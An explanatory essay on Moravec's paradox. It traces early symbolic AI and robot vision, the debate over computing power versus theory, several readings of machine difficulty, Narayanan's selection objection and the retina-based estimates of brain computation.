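# The expected order of AI capabilities: perception and motor skill before abstract reasoning

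## Early programs that could reason and robots that could barely see

Moravec's paradox is the claim that it is easier to make machines reason at an adult's level than to make them perceive and move as well as a small child. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked on robot vision at Stanford University in the 1970s before moving to Carnegie Mellon University. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a similar observation in the 1980s. So did Rodney Brooks, who helped Moravec with a robot at Stanford and later built robots at MIT that sensed and acted without a separate reasoning program.

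Moravec also used the claim to predict that robots would first acquire sensorimotor skill, the ability to perceive their surroundings and move in them, in roughly the order that animals evolved it. They would acquire general reasoning last, by about 2040. Instead, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, produced image recognition, then language, then research-level mathematics, while robot hands still lag. But the forecast looked sensible to someone who had worked with the machines of the 1960s and 1970s.

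### Programs that reasoned

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers wrote programs that reasoned by applying hand-written rules to symbols, an approach called symbolic AI. A symbol could stand for a checkers piece, a logical statement or a term in an equation. Allen Newell, who co-wrote one of the first such programs, recalled in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983) that most computer specialists of the time saw the computer as a machine for handling numbers and measured a computation by how many multiplications it required. AI researchers were proud that their programs could prove theorems or play games without any multiplications.

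The main technique was heuristic search. The programmer describes a problem as a starting position, a goal and a set of permitted steps. There are usually too many sequences of steps to try them all, so the program uses heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a solution. It uses them to choose the next step, rate the resulting position and compare that position with the goal.

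*A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961), a doctoral thesis that Minsky supervised at MIT, presented SAINT, a program that used many of the tricks students use to integrate formulas. In a paper of the same title, Slagle reported that SAINT attempted 54 problems from MIT freshman final examinations and solved 52, at an average of two minutes each. Slagle put its performance at about the level of a good college freshman.

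Programs did nearly as well at games. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, revised in 1978, Moravec (1976) wrote that Arthur Samuel's checkers program occasionally beat champions and that chess programs played at a good amateur level. In the *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, which sought funding from the US Defense Department's research agency, MIT researchers called programs for hard technical problems "almost routine", provided that the necessary knowledge fitted into restricted forms. They were much less confident about vision, learning and natural language.

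### Cameras, arms and blocks

Researchers began to connect cameras and mechanical arms to their computers around 1965, partly to give the reasoning programs something richer to reason about. A camera picture enters a computer as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point, and a good picture needs about a million of them. Nothing in the grid marks where one object stops and the next begins. The first vision programs therefore dealt only with bright blocks on a dark table.

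Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, recalled that robot programs for finding and grabbing blocks were larger than the earlier calculus and game programs and ran on more powerful computers, yet succeeded only sometimes, with luck. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, wrote that the best robot programs of the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed completely, and did much worse than a six-month-old child. The reasoning programs, by contrast, worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen.

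Slagle's examination results support the comparison with a freshman, but the comparison with a baby rests only on Moravec's impression, although few people who have watched a baby reach for a block would dispute it. SAINT also received its problems already written in symbols, whereas the block-finding programs had to extract a description of the scene from raw numbers. Moravec regarded this extraction as the hard part, and gave chess as an example. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had machines that played at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces.

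Shakey, a mobile robot that SRI in California had running by about 1970, combined a reasoning program with a vision program. Its planner, STRIPS, stored the conditions each action required and the changes it produced, and chained actions together until they reached a goal. When asked to push a block off a platform, it planned to find a wedge, push the wedge against the platform, drive up it and push the block off. In 1984 Moravec still considered STRIPS unmatched. Shakey's vision program, however, worked only among clean walls and a few large smooth objects, and took about an hour to find a block and a ramp. These limits were partly due to neglect, because Shakey's designers cared most about logical problem solving and left vision and motor control largely to staff engineers and undergraduates, who coded the vision inefficiently.

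### The Stanford Cart

Moravec had the opposite priorities for his own robot, the Cart. Mechanical engineers at Stanford had built it in the early 1960s to study how a person on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon, and the university's AI laboratory took it over after the study. The Cart was the size of a card table, with one television camera and a radio link to a large computer that did all the processing.

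In his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) explained how the Cart found its way. It stopped and slid its camera sideways along a track to take pictures from several positions. The program picked out distinctive points in one picture and searched for the same points in the others. Near objects shift more than distant ones when the camera moves, so the size of the shift gave the distance. Any point far enough above the floor, but not too high, counted as a possible obstacle. The program then planned a path around the obstacles, drove the Cart forward about a metre, and began again.

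The sliding camera was a late addition. An earlier version of the program took its second viewpoint from the Cart's forward motion and miscalculated the geometry 10 to 20 percent of the time. A trip took about twenty steps, so even at a 10 percent failure rate only about one trip in eight would have been free of errors. Moravec got the idea for the slider from lizards he was keeping, which swayed their heads from side to side before they pounced on a fly.

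With the slider, the Cart worked, but slowly and unreliably. It moved one metre every ten to fifteen minutes and completed several 20-metre indoor courses, each in about five hours and with three or four swerves. Outdoors it steered around two obstacles and hit a third, partly because the shadows moved during its slow run. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979*, blunders occurred every few tens of metres, and this was the state of the art.

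### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec blamed robots' poor vision on slow computers. He measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where one instruction does about as much work as adding two ten-digit numbers. A speed of 1 MIPS is ample for a calculus problem, which contains only a handful of symbols, but very little for processing a picture. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) calculated that the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, needed at least ten seconds to run one simple filter over a picture of 256 by 256 points, the resolution of the Cart's camera. The filter takes about 150 instructions per point and is only a first step towards finding an object.

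AI researchers' computers stayed near 1 MIPS from about 1960 to 1990, even though computing became enormously cheaper. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, gave a financial explanation. In the early 1960s AI programs ran on the supercomputers of the day. The field's promise then faded, and its researchers struggled through the 1970s on old hardware. In the 1980s they spent the savings from cheaper computing on more computers instead of faster ones, going from one machine per department to one per project and then one per desk. The price of 1 MIPS fell from about a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands by the mid-1980s, according to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, but the speed available to any single program hardly changed.

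1 MIPS is a round figure. The website Cyberneticzoo, in its history of the *Stanford Cart*, gives about 2.5 MIPS for the computer that drove the Cart in its last years. The largest scientific computers of the mid-1970s ran about 100 times as fast as the common model of the PDP-10, and nuclear weapons laboratories kept buying new ones. Chess programmers got access to such machines because chess brought prestige to the companies that made them. The machines were too expensive to make sense for a robot. Moravec pointed out that the computer would at best replace a human driver whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

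### What was missing: speed or theory?

Few of Moravec's colleagues agreed that speed was the problem. His adviser John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory, argued that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec remembered him joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The dominant opinion in the AI laboratories was similarly that 1 MIPS was enough for any human skill, given the right program. Moravec later granted that this opinion was defensible in the 1970s, because reasoning programs performed at modest human levels on such machines.

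Moravec's work on stereo vision had led him to the opposite conclusion. In the 1976 essay on raw power, he estimated by comparing nervous tissue with vision programs that computers were about a million times too slow. He drew an analogy with the history of flight. Inventors with weak engines struggled for every gram of lift, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics afterwards. Similarly, he thought, slow computers forced researchers to look for efficient shortcuts that might not exist, while fast ones would let them try crude methods side by side and improve the best.

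McCarthy read the essay and wrote a page of objections, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of the time could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision" if someone programmed them well enough. The "perhaps" applies to vision, the skill that Moravec worked on. McCarthy also conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in processing power that Moravec wanted.

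McCarthy objected most sharply to Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that only the machinery was too slow to run them. He called this "simply false". Using Moravec's own estimates, he calculated that a PDP-10 should be able to process a picture of a million points fully in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if the method existed, he could run it and show the result.

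This is a good argument. A slow computer with enough time can do whatever a fast one does, so slow hardware alone cannot explain why nobody had a program that could recognise the contents of an ordinary picture even once. But the argument does not answer Moravec's point about experiment. Researchers find a working method by trying many that fail, and at two days per picture, a test on a thousand pictures would have taken five years. They may therefore have been unable to find the missing theory with a 1 MIPS machine.

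Neither McCarthy nor Moravec changed his position much. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, written for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) said that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. Moravec, in *ripples and puddles*, allowed that this could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. But when the economist Robin Hanson pressed him on the long plateau, Moravec described the attitude of McCarthy and others as a minor reason for it (Hanson and Moravec, 1998).

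### Newell's "myth"

The belief that reasoning is easy for machines and perception hard was already old when Moravec made it famous in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In 1983, Newell had called it a "myth" and traced it to a division of labour between 1955 and 1965. One group of engineers worked on recognising letters, speech and images using continuous mathematics, while AI researchers worked on games, theorems and puzzles using symbols. Each group chose tasks that suited its tools. The recognition tasks seemed intellectually shallow to the AI researchers. According to Newell, this contrast led to the idea that the higher human faculties were relatively easy to automate and the ones humans share with animals very difficult.

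Newell wrote only a few sentences on the matter and offered no direct evidence that the belief was wrong. He also warned readers that he was a partisan in parts of the history, and he had spent his career on the problem-solving side. Elsewhere in the same chapter, though, he recorded evidence that reasoning had not been easy to automate. In the late 1960s researchers hoped to put a general theorem-proving program at the centre of every AI system. Within a few years it was clear that such programs could handle only trivial tasks, and real mathematics seemed as far away as ever. Early programs had also failed at common-sense reasoning. Moravec himself had listed it in 1976, beside seeing and hearing, among the abilities in which computers had been most disappointing.

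## What "harder for machines" means

Newell's "myth" and Moravec's claim both depend on the words "easy" and "hard", and neither man defined them. A task can be hard for a machine because it needs a very fast computer, because programmers need decades to find a method that works, or because a neural network needs more examples than anyone has collected. These are different claims, so evidence against one may not be evidence against another.

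### Moravec's, Minsky's and Pinker's versions

In *Mind Children*, Moravec called it "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He was comparing particular skills, not everything people find hard with everything they find easy. He also used adults as the standard for reasoning and a baby as the standard for perception, which makes the claim stronger than if he had used adults for both. He added that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult" and only seems difficult when people do it.

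Three years later, in *The Universal Robot*, Moravec wrote that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting "in an absolute sense". He roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a human at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of rational thought such as playing chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable in perception, the control of movement and common-sense knowledge.

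Only arithmetic has anything close to a direct comparison between people and machines. In 1989 a new computer spent a few months calculating pi to more than a billion decimal places. The longest calculation by hand, which William Shanks finished in 1873, took several years, ran to 707 digits and was wrong after the 527th. For perception, Moravec instead compared computers with nervous tissue. He used the same three steps in a December 2000 article, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, writing that the first computers did the work of thousands of clerks, reasoned like single human beginners, and took hours to grasp a few blocks.

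Minsky reached his version by building a robot. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert set out to combine a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer into a machine that could play with children's blocks. The machine needed hundreds of small programs, some of which only checked that each planned step had happened. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky wrote that many everyday problems proved much more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard.

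Minsky's main example is a robot building a tower, which must not pull a block out of the tower when it next needs one. This has little to do with seeing or moving. It is common sense to a person, but a programmer has to work out how a program can recognise that an object already serves an earlier goal. Unlike Moravec, Minsky therefore drew the line between everyday competence of all kinds and the problems that adults regard as difficult. He thought we can't trust offhand judgments about which human abilities are simple, because "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

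The psychologist Steven Pinker turned the idea into a slogan in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His version leaves out the specific skills Moravec named, and is the closest to how people now use Moravec's name.

### Four readings

A task is hard on the computation reading if a machine needs many operations per second to do it at human speed. It is hard on the design reading if programmers need a lot of work or insight to find a method, and on the data reading if a learning system needs more examples than are available. On the popular reading, whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. Unlike the other three, this reading doesn't measure anything about the machine.

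Moravec held the computation reading. In 1991 he estimated that the first universal robots, his name for mass-produced machines that could do almost any simple chore, would need about a billion operations per second to navigate, find objects and move their arms, about a thousand times what desktop computers and robots then had. He also held the design reading. In the same essay he listed fashionable 1980s methods, including expert systems, fuzzy logic and neural networks, and complained that each produced a few showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. He wrote that making a machine see, hear or act reliably is "much, much more difficult than naive intuition leads us to believe".

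The amount of computation a task requires depends on the method, because computation and design effort can partly replace each other. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec considered copying a brain neuron by neuron. Programmers would not have to find an efficient method for, say, detecting edges, but they would need an enormous computer. A more abstract program would run on a smaller computer, but programmers would have to find it among a much larger range of possible programs. Moravec allowed that humanlike intelligence might be possible on the computers of 2000, and that writing the program might take lifetimes of work by geniuses. Unlike McCarthy, he was unwilling to make that bet.

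The idea that a task is harder for machines when they have less data to learn from dates mostly from the era of deep learning. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) expects machines to take over a task earlier if they can train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Moravec expected later robots to learn from experience, but he did not attribute the gap he saw in his own day to a shortage of examples. The programs he compared used mostly hand-written methods.

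Moravec's own scale contradicts the popular reading. Chess and theorem-proving are hard for people, yet he rated computers as only level with people there. In *ripples and puddles* he also wrote that a deep ability to see shapes and symmetries guides geometric proofs, and that creative work owes more to such deep processes than to step-by-step procedure. If so, creative work, which is hard for most people, should be hard for machines too. But he gave the popular reading some support in the same essay, where he wrote that reasoning programs excel because they do efficiently what humans do awkwardly and animals cannot do at all.

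A weaker form of the popular reading holds that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Erdil starts from this version, writing that the two correlate "at best weakly". The popular reading itself requires a strong negative correlation, which would make human difficulty very useful to a forecaster.

### Polanyi's observation

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell," a point that writers on automation often set beside Moravec's. People drive in traffic and recognise friends' faces without following rules they could write down. The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014. It matters for automation because programmers cannot hand-code rules that nobody can state.

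Seeing and walking involve a great deal of tacit knowledge, so Polanyi's observation and Moravec's claim often apply to the same tasks. But Moravec distinguished between them. He gave two reasons why reasoning programs become unwieldy when programmers apply them to unconscious skills. The first is Polanyi's, that people can't observe these skills. The second is that unconscious processing involves billions of noisy nerve signals, compared with the few bits of information that pass through conscious thought.

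A task can be hard for a machine because nobody can state the rules for it or because it takes too much computing power. The retina is an example of the second. Moravec described it as the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system, and vision researchers had already written programs that detect edges and motion in a similar way. But he estimated that a computer needed a billion computations per second to do this as fast as the eye, which in 1991 meant a world-leading supercomputer. Face recognition is the reverse case. People still can't state the rules they use to recognise faces, but a network can learn to do it from labelled photographs without being given any rules.

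Tacit knowledge also extends beyond manual skill. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used language models to score about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The scores covered tacit knowledge, the abundance of training data, how much people vary in performance, and how much better the brain's methods suit the task than those of neural networks. Tacit knowledge scores rose with wages. Schaal links this to evidence that AI has so far hurt experienced workers less than people starting their careers.

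### Arithmetic, chess, faces and common sense

Arithmetic is easy for machines on every reading of "harder". People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, but computers could do it in the 1950s. The task takes few operations, schoolbooks give the method, and a calculator needs no examples to learn from. Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century machine added numbers with a few cogwheels. Moravec explains the human difficulty by saying that a clerk handles only a handful of symbols and spends most of the effort keeping everything else out of mind, such as noise in the corridor or family worries. If he is right, the strain people feel reflects how poorly the brain suits arithmetic much more than how difficult arithmetic is.

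Chess is a less clear case. The design reading fits Moravec's contrast between choosing a move and moving the piece, because searching through possible moves was an old technique and there was no comparable technique for controlling robot hands.

Chess is a harder case for the computation reading. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that chess machines reached champion level with about a thirtieth of human processing power. He put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, so champion chess took more than 3 million. On the same scale, the retina's work comes to 1,000 MIPS, about the same as the billion operations per second he gave for the first universal robot. By his own figures, choosing a champion's move took thousands of times more computation than finding a piece and picking it up. The comparison is not quite fair, because he expected only reptile-level competence from that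 first robot and nobody had yet built one to check the estimate. But it shows that "reasoning needs little computation" is true of a decent amateur game and not of a world-class one, so the claim needs to state the level of performance for both the reasoning and the perception or motor skill.

Recognising a face is easy for people, and for decades it was hard for machines on every reading. By 2000 Moravec could report vision systems that tracked and analysed faces in real time. Erdil gives the similar example of drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, at which programs matched people only in the 2010s. Such tasks still take far more operations than a multiplication, so the ranking is unchanged on the computation reading. It has changed on the design and data readings, because researchers now have both a method and the photographs. Face recognition was a favourite example for the popular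 reading, but it no longer fits because it is now easy for both people and machines.

Common sense does not fit a simple division between reasoning and perception. In 1991 Moravec classed it as hard for machines, along with seeing and moving. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Common sense was hard partly because of the design effort it required. Cyc, a ten-year project in Texas to write down everyday knowledge as logical sentences, was expected to need more than a hundred million of them. It was also hard to compute with, since each new fact can interact with all the others and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Language models get much of this knowledge from text, so part of the problem is now one of data.

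*CogToM* (2026) tested language models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. On most kinds of task, the models' average accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answers. On one group of tasks, the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30%. *CogToM* attributes this to Moravec's paradox, which is popularly read as saying that what is easy for people is hard for machines. That explanation may be premature, because experts can also agree on hard questions, as two mathematicians can about a difficult proof. And if the models' accuracy is close to the experts' agreement rate on most kinds of task, the results as a whole count against the popular reading more than for it.

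### Narayanan's selection objection

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody has tested the popular reading, and that it seems true only because of the tasks AI researchers choose to discuss. His essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, sorts tasks into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI. Researchers care about tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, because they make good tests of progress. They also care about tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, because they make useful products.

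The remaining two cells get little attention. Measuring a picture's brightness and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both people and machines, and programmers routinely solve thousands of such problems. Picking hit songs, predicting share prices and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both, so serious researchers mostly leave them alone. Anyone who ignores these two cells will see a strong negative relationship between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for machines.

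Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 tasks, 25 in each cell, and that researchers discuss only 5 from each of the neglected cells.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, 5 discussed | 25 tasks, all discussed |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, all discussed | 25 tasks, 5 discussed |

We can score each task 0 for easy and 1 for hard, once for people and once for AI. Because half the tasks here are easy and half are hard for each, the correlation is the share of tasks on which people and AI match minus the share on which they differ. Among all 100 tasks, that is 50/100 − 50/100 = 0. Among the 60 tasks that researchers discuss, people and AI match on 10 and differ on 50, so the correlation is 10/60 − 50/60, or about −0.67. A forecaster who saw only those 60 would infer a strong negative relationship that doesn't exist across all 100.

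Selection can even reverse the sign of the correlation. If each matching cell contains 35 tasks and each of the other cells contains 15, the true correlation is +0.4. If researchers again discuss only a fifth of the matching tasks, they see 14 matches and 30 differences, and the correlation among the tasks they discuss is about −0.36.

This arithmetic shows only that selection could have produced the popular reading. The figure of 25 tasks per cell is made up, and nobody has counted how many tasks each cell really contains. It's also unclear how to count them, since recognising a face could be one task or a separate task for every kind of lighting. Until someone fixes a list, there is no fact about whether the correlation across "all tasks" is negative or zero.

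Two studies from 2026 offer partial evidence from fixed lists, and both find a positive relationship. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how hard individual puzzles were for people and for three AI models, across five families: arithmetic, mazes, rook placement, Minesweeper and sudoku. The average correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between the models were similar, at 0.60 to 0.72. Some individual correlations were too imprecise to mean much, such as 0.17 between people and GPT on sudoku. Within a family, puzzles that are harder for people are usually harder for the models too. This comparison doesn't show whether puzzles as a group are easier for machines than tasks such as folding shirts.

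*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on a more varied set of long computer tasks. Of the tasks expected to be hard for people, 76.3% were hard for the agents, meaning that five models averaged a score below 0.3. The share was 57.4% for tasks of medium human difficulty and 44.4% for easy ones, so human difficulty predicted agent difficulty only loosely. Short, routine tasks were still hard for agents when they required close timing between seeing and acting, or checking across pictures, sound and text. These are roughly the exceptions Moravec would have expected. But benchmarks have a selection problem, because designers learn little from a task that every model passes and so have a reason to leave it out.

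### The narrow claim and a fair test

Several readers of AI as Normal Technology replied that Narayanan had refuted something Moravec never said. One wrote that Moravec's claim was never meant to be exhaustive. Another argued that the claim compares physical reality with abstractions, which take far less information to describe. A chess position fits into 32 bytes, because each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, and four bits are enough to record which. No practical amount of storage could hold a description of the full physical state of a flower.

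The reply is right about the 1988 text. Moravec compared checkers and intelligence tests with perception and mobility, and adding noughts and crosses or the stock market doesn't change that comparison. The reply is a weaker defence of the general claim that reasoning is easier than perception, because the result still depends on which examples of each skill are chosen. Measuring the brightness of a picture is a perceptual task that is trivial for a machine. Narayanan points out that the old symbolic programs worked well only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and broke down in open ones, where reasoning needs common sense. Comparing chess with walking therefore gives a different answer from comparing legal argument with reading a barcode.

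The narrow claim also predicts less. It doesn't rank two kinds of office work by how hard they are for machines, or rank walking against threading a needle. People who use the paradox to forecast which jobs AI will take next need a broader claim, and Narayanan's objection applies to that broader claim.

A fair test would start with a list of tasks drawn up by someone who didn't know how well machines do them. Independent judges, also unaware of machine results, would label each task as mainly sensorimotor, mainly reasoning or mixed. The testers would then need a measure of difficulty for people, but difficulty can mean several things. Another of Narayanan's readers complained that he had lumped together tasks that are difficult to learn, tasks that take a long time and tasks that are merely unpleasant. The reader wrote that soccer is difficult to learn, while searching the web is easy for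 anyone who can read. Erdil suggests that people judge difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the typical one, which would explain why chess seems harder than controlling one's muscles. The hours of practice a beginner needs to reach a stated level would be a cleaner measure, though hard to apply to skills that everyone picks up in infancy.

For machines, each meaning of "harder" needs its own measure: operations per second, years of programmers' work, or training examples. All three would have to be measured for the same level of performance and the same date, and repeating the measurements some years later would show which rankings had changed. Programmers' work would be the hardest to record, because later projects build on earlier ones and nobody tracks the total.

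Schaal's 19,000 tasks come closest to a suitable list, but they are not yet a test. The scores are language models' judgments of the tasks, not measurements of machines doing them. Scores from different reasoning models correlate above 0.8, so they are consistent, but they could still be wrong. The index also assumes, based on Moravec's paradox, that high variation between people is a sign that a task is easier to automate. Its finding that management and science jobs are the most exposed, and maintenance and construction jobs the least, therefore partly follows from that assumption. The list also covers only paid work, so it leaves out most of what a one-year-old can do.

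## The arguments from computing power and from evolution

Nobody has run a test like that, so the case for Moravec's narrow claim still depends on two arguments he made himself. One compares the computing power that perception and reasoning need, and the other compares how long natural selection has worked on them. The argument from computing power uses an important step from the evolutionary one, so the two are less independent than they look.

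### The retina sum

Moravec could not count the operations a brain performs, so he started from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because vision programs could already do similar work. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article, spelled out the sum. The retina's processing circuitry covers about a million small regions of the image and checks each one for an edge or a movement about ten times a second. An efficient vision program needs at least 100 instructions for one such check. Multiplying these figures gives the speed of a computer that could do the same job:

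1 million regions × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The retina's circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much. If each gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of that circuitry, the whole brain is equivalent to a 75-million-MIPS computer. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million MIPS.

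Moravec's estimate of the brain's total computing power was never precise. In 1991 he used the same billion operations per second for the retina but only 10 trillion for the brain, a tenth of his later figure. In 2003 he called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation". But the claim about order depends only on the premise that perception and movement take far more computing than reasoning, and the retina alone supports that. The theorem-proving and calculus programs of the 1960s ran on computers of about 1 MIPS or less, a thousandth of what it takes to find edges and motion as fast as the eye does.

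In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. According to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. That is about 150 trillion instructions, enough to imitate one retina for 42 hours.

In this comparison, however, Moravec measured reasoning by the computing power that programs used, and perception by the amount of brain tissue that works on it. If he had also measured arithmetic by brain tissue, long division would seem to need millions of MIPS, although a pocket calculator can do it with almost no computing power. The brain is poorly suited to arithmetic. Moravec estimated that a brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would be a million times faster than a 1 MIPS computer.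 The amount of brain tissue behind a skill therefore shows how much computing the skill requires only if the brain performs it efficiently. Moravec thought, based on evolution, that the brain was efficient at seeing but inefficient at arithmetic.

### Is the retina typical?

The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also published readers' comments on it and his replies. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections, and other readers raised several.

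Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain. The retina is highly optimised and repetitive, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same space. Sandberg also preferred to compare neuron counts rather than tissue weight. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would put it at 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but a smaller multiplier implies that Moravec's figure was too large. He then treated the cortex as about 100 million groups of neurons and counted the signals that pass between them. That gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure and at least a thousand times his own estimate from neuron counts.

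Moravec replied that weight was the better guide. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to get as much useful computing as it could from each gram, regardless of the number of cells. He agreed that the retina was unusual but could not say whether this made his total too high or too low. The total would be too high if the retina packs in more computing than average tissue, which it may do because vision matters so much and the retina must be thin enough to let light through. But the rest of the brain doesn't need to be transparent, so it may have evolved better designs, which would make the total too low.

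Another reader, Paul Hughes, suggested that protein structures inside neurons might raise the brain's computing power a hundredfold. Moravec answered that his estimate compared the retina's output with a program's output, so it already covered whatever happens inside the cells, unless the retina produces results that nobody has suspected.

Moravec also used chess to check his estimate for the whole brain. He based his figure of 3 million MIPS for champion-level chess on Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would fit the estimate for the whole brain. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth would have sounded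 plausible too if the estimate for the brain had been ten times higher.

Later work is still broadly consistent with Moravec's total. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks. This is about ten times Moravec's figure, since a FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, is roughly comparable to one of his instructions.

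Errors of this size affect dates more than order. Moravec assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubled every year, and at that rate a hundredfold error shifts a forecast by less than seven years. The order of skills would change only if the tissue used for reasoning computes much more, or much less, per gram than the tissue used for vision. Sandberg's remark about the cortex raises this possibility, but the cortex handles both reasoning and much of vision, and nobody in the exchange had separate figures for the two.

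### Does computing power set the pace?

Even if seeing takes far more computing than calculus, machines will learn to see later only if a lack of computing power is what holds them back. Moravec argued that it was, because robots had improved as their computers did. A vision program could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow a patch of grey shading with 10, and follow a road with about 100. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle crossed the United States, steering itself more than 95 percent of the time with a 25 MIPS laptop. Similarly, programs that could read most printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples came after 100 MIPS.

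Hanson objected that these examples were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided chess and the recognition of images, speech and handwriting because they expected slow computers to limit progress. They chose problems that they thought were limited instead by how much their programs knew about the world. If they were right, faster computers would not speed up progress on those problems, and Moravec had looked only at the fields where his rule was most likely to hold. Narayanan similarly objects that the popular version of the paradox rests on a biased sample.

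Moravec answered that Newell, McCarthy and their followers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to build intelligence from the conscious surface of human thought. Most human intelligence, he wrote, is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether he would then admit that faster computers might not help with acquiring that knowledge. Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as a few researchers suddenly receiving enormous computers. He thought that under existing conditions, computing power determined the rate of progress.

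Hanson had also asked why, in that case, research agencies didn't dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec gave an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would reach human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with very expensive machines would have enough computing power by year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in time, because many discoveries depend on luck. This concedes that progress depends on the number of experiments as well as the speed of the computer. If so, a skill can arrive late because few people have worked on it, or because each experiment on it is slow, as experiments with real robots are.

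The physicist Włodzisław Duch objected more generally that speed was necessary but that a machine also needed the right structure. He noted that Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had also emphasised speed, measured in logical inferences per second, and that little had come of it. Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse, whose brain is about a thousandth the size of a human's, to think like a person. AI researchers, he said, had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak.

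The history of computer vision mostly supports Moravec on this point. Narayanan, who is otherwise hostile to the paradox, writes in AI as Normal Technology that researchers had largely worked out the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s. Object recognition did not improve dramatically until about 2012, because deep learning needed graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Researchers had only recently begun using them for AI. Hardware therefore held back a working method for decades, though it was not the method Moravec expected. He had told Sandberg that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much superior to neural networks for robots.

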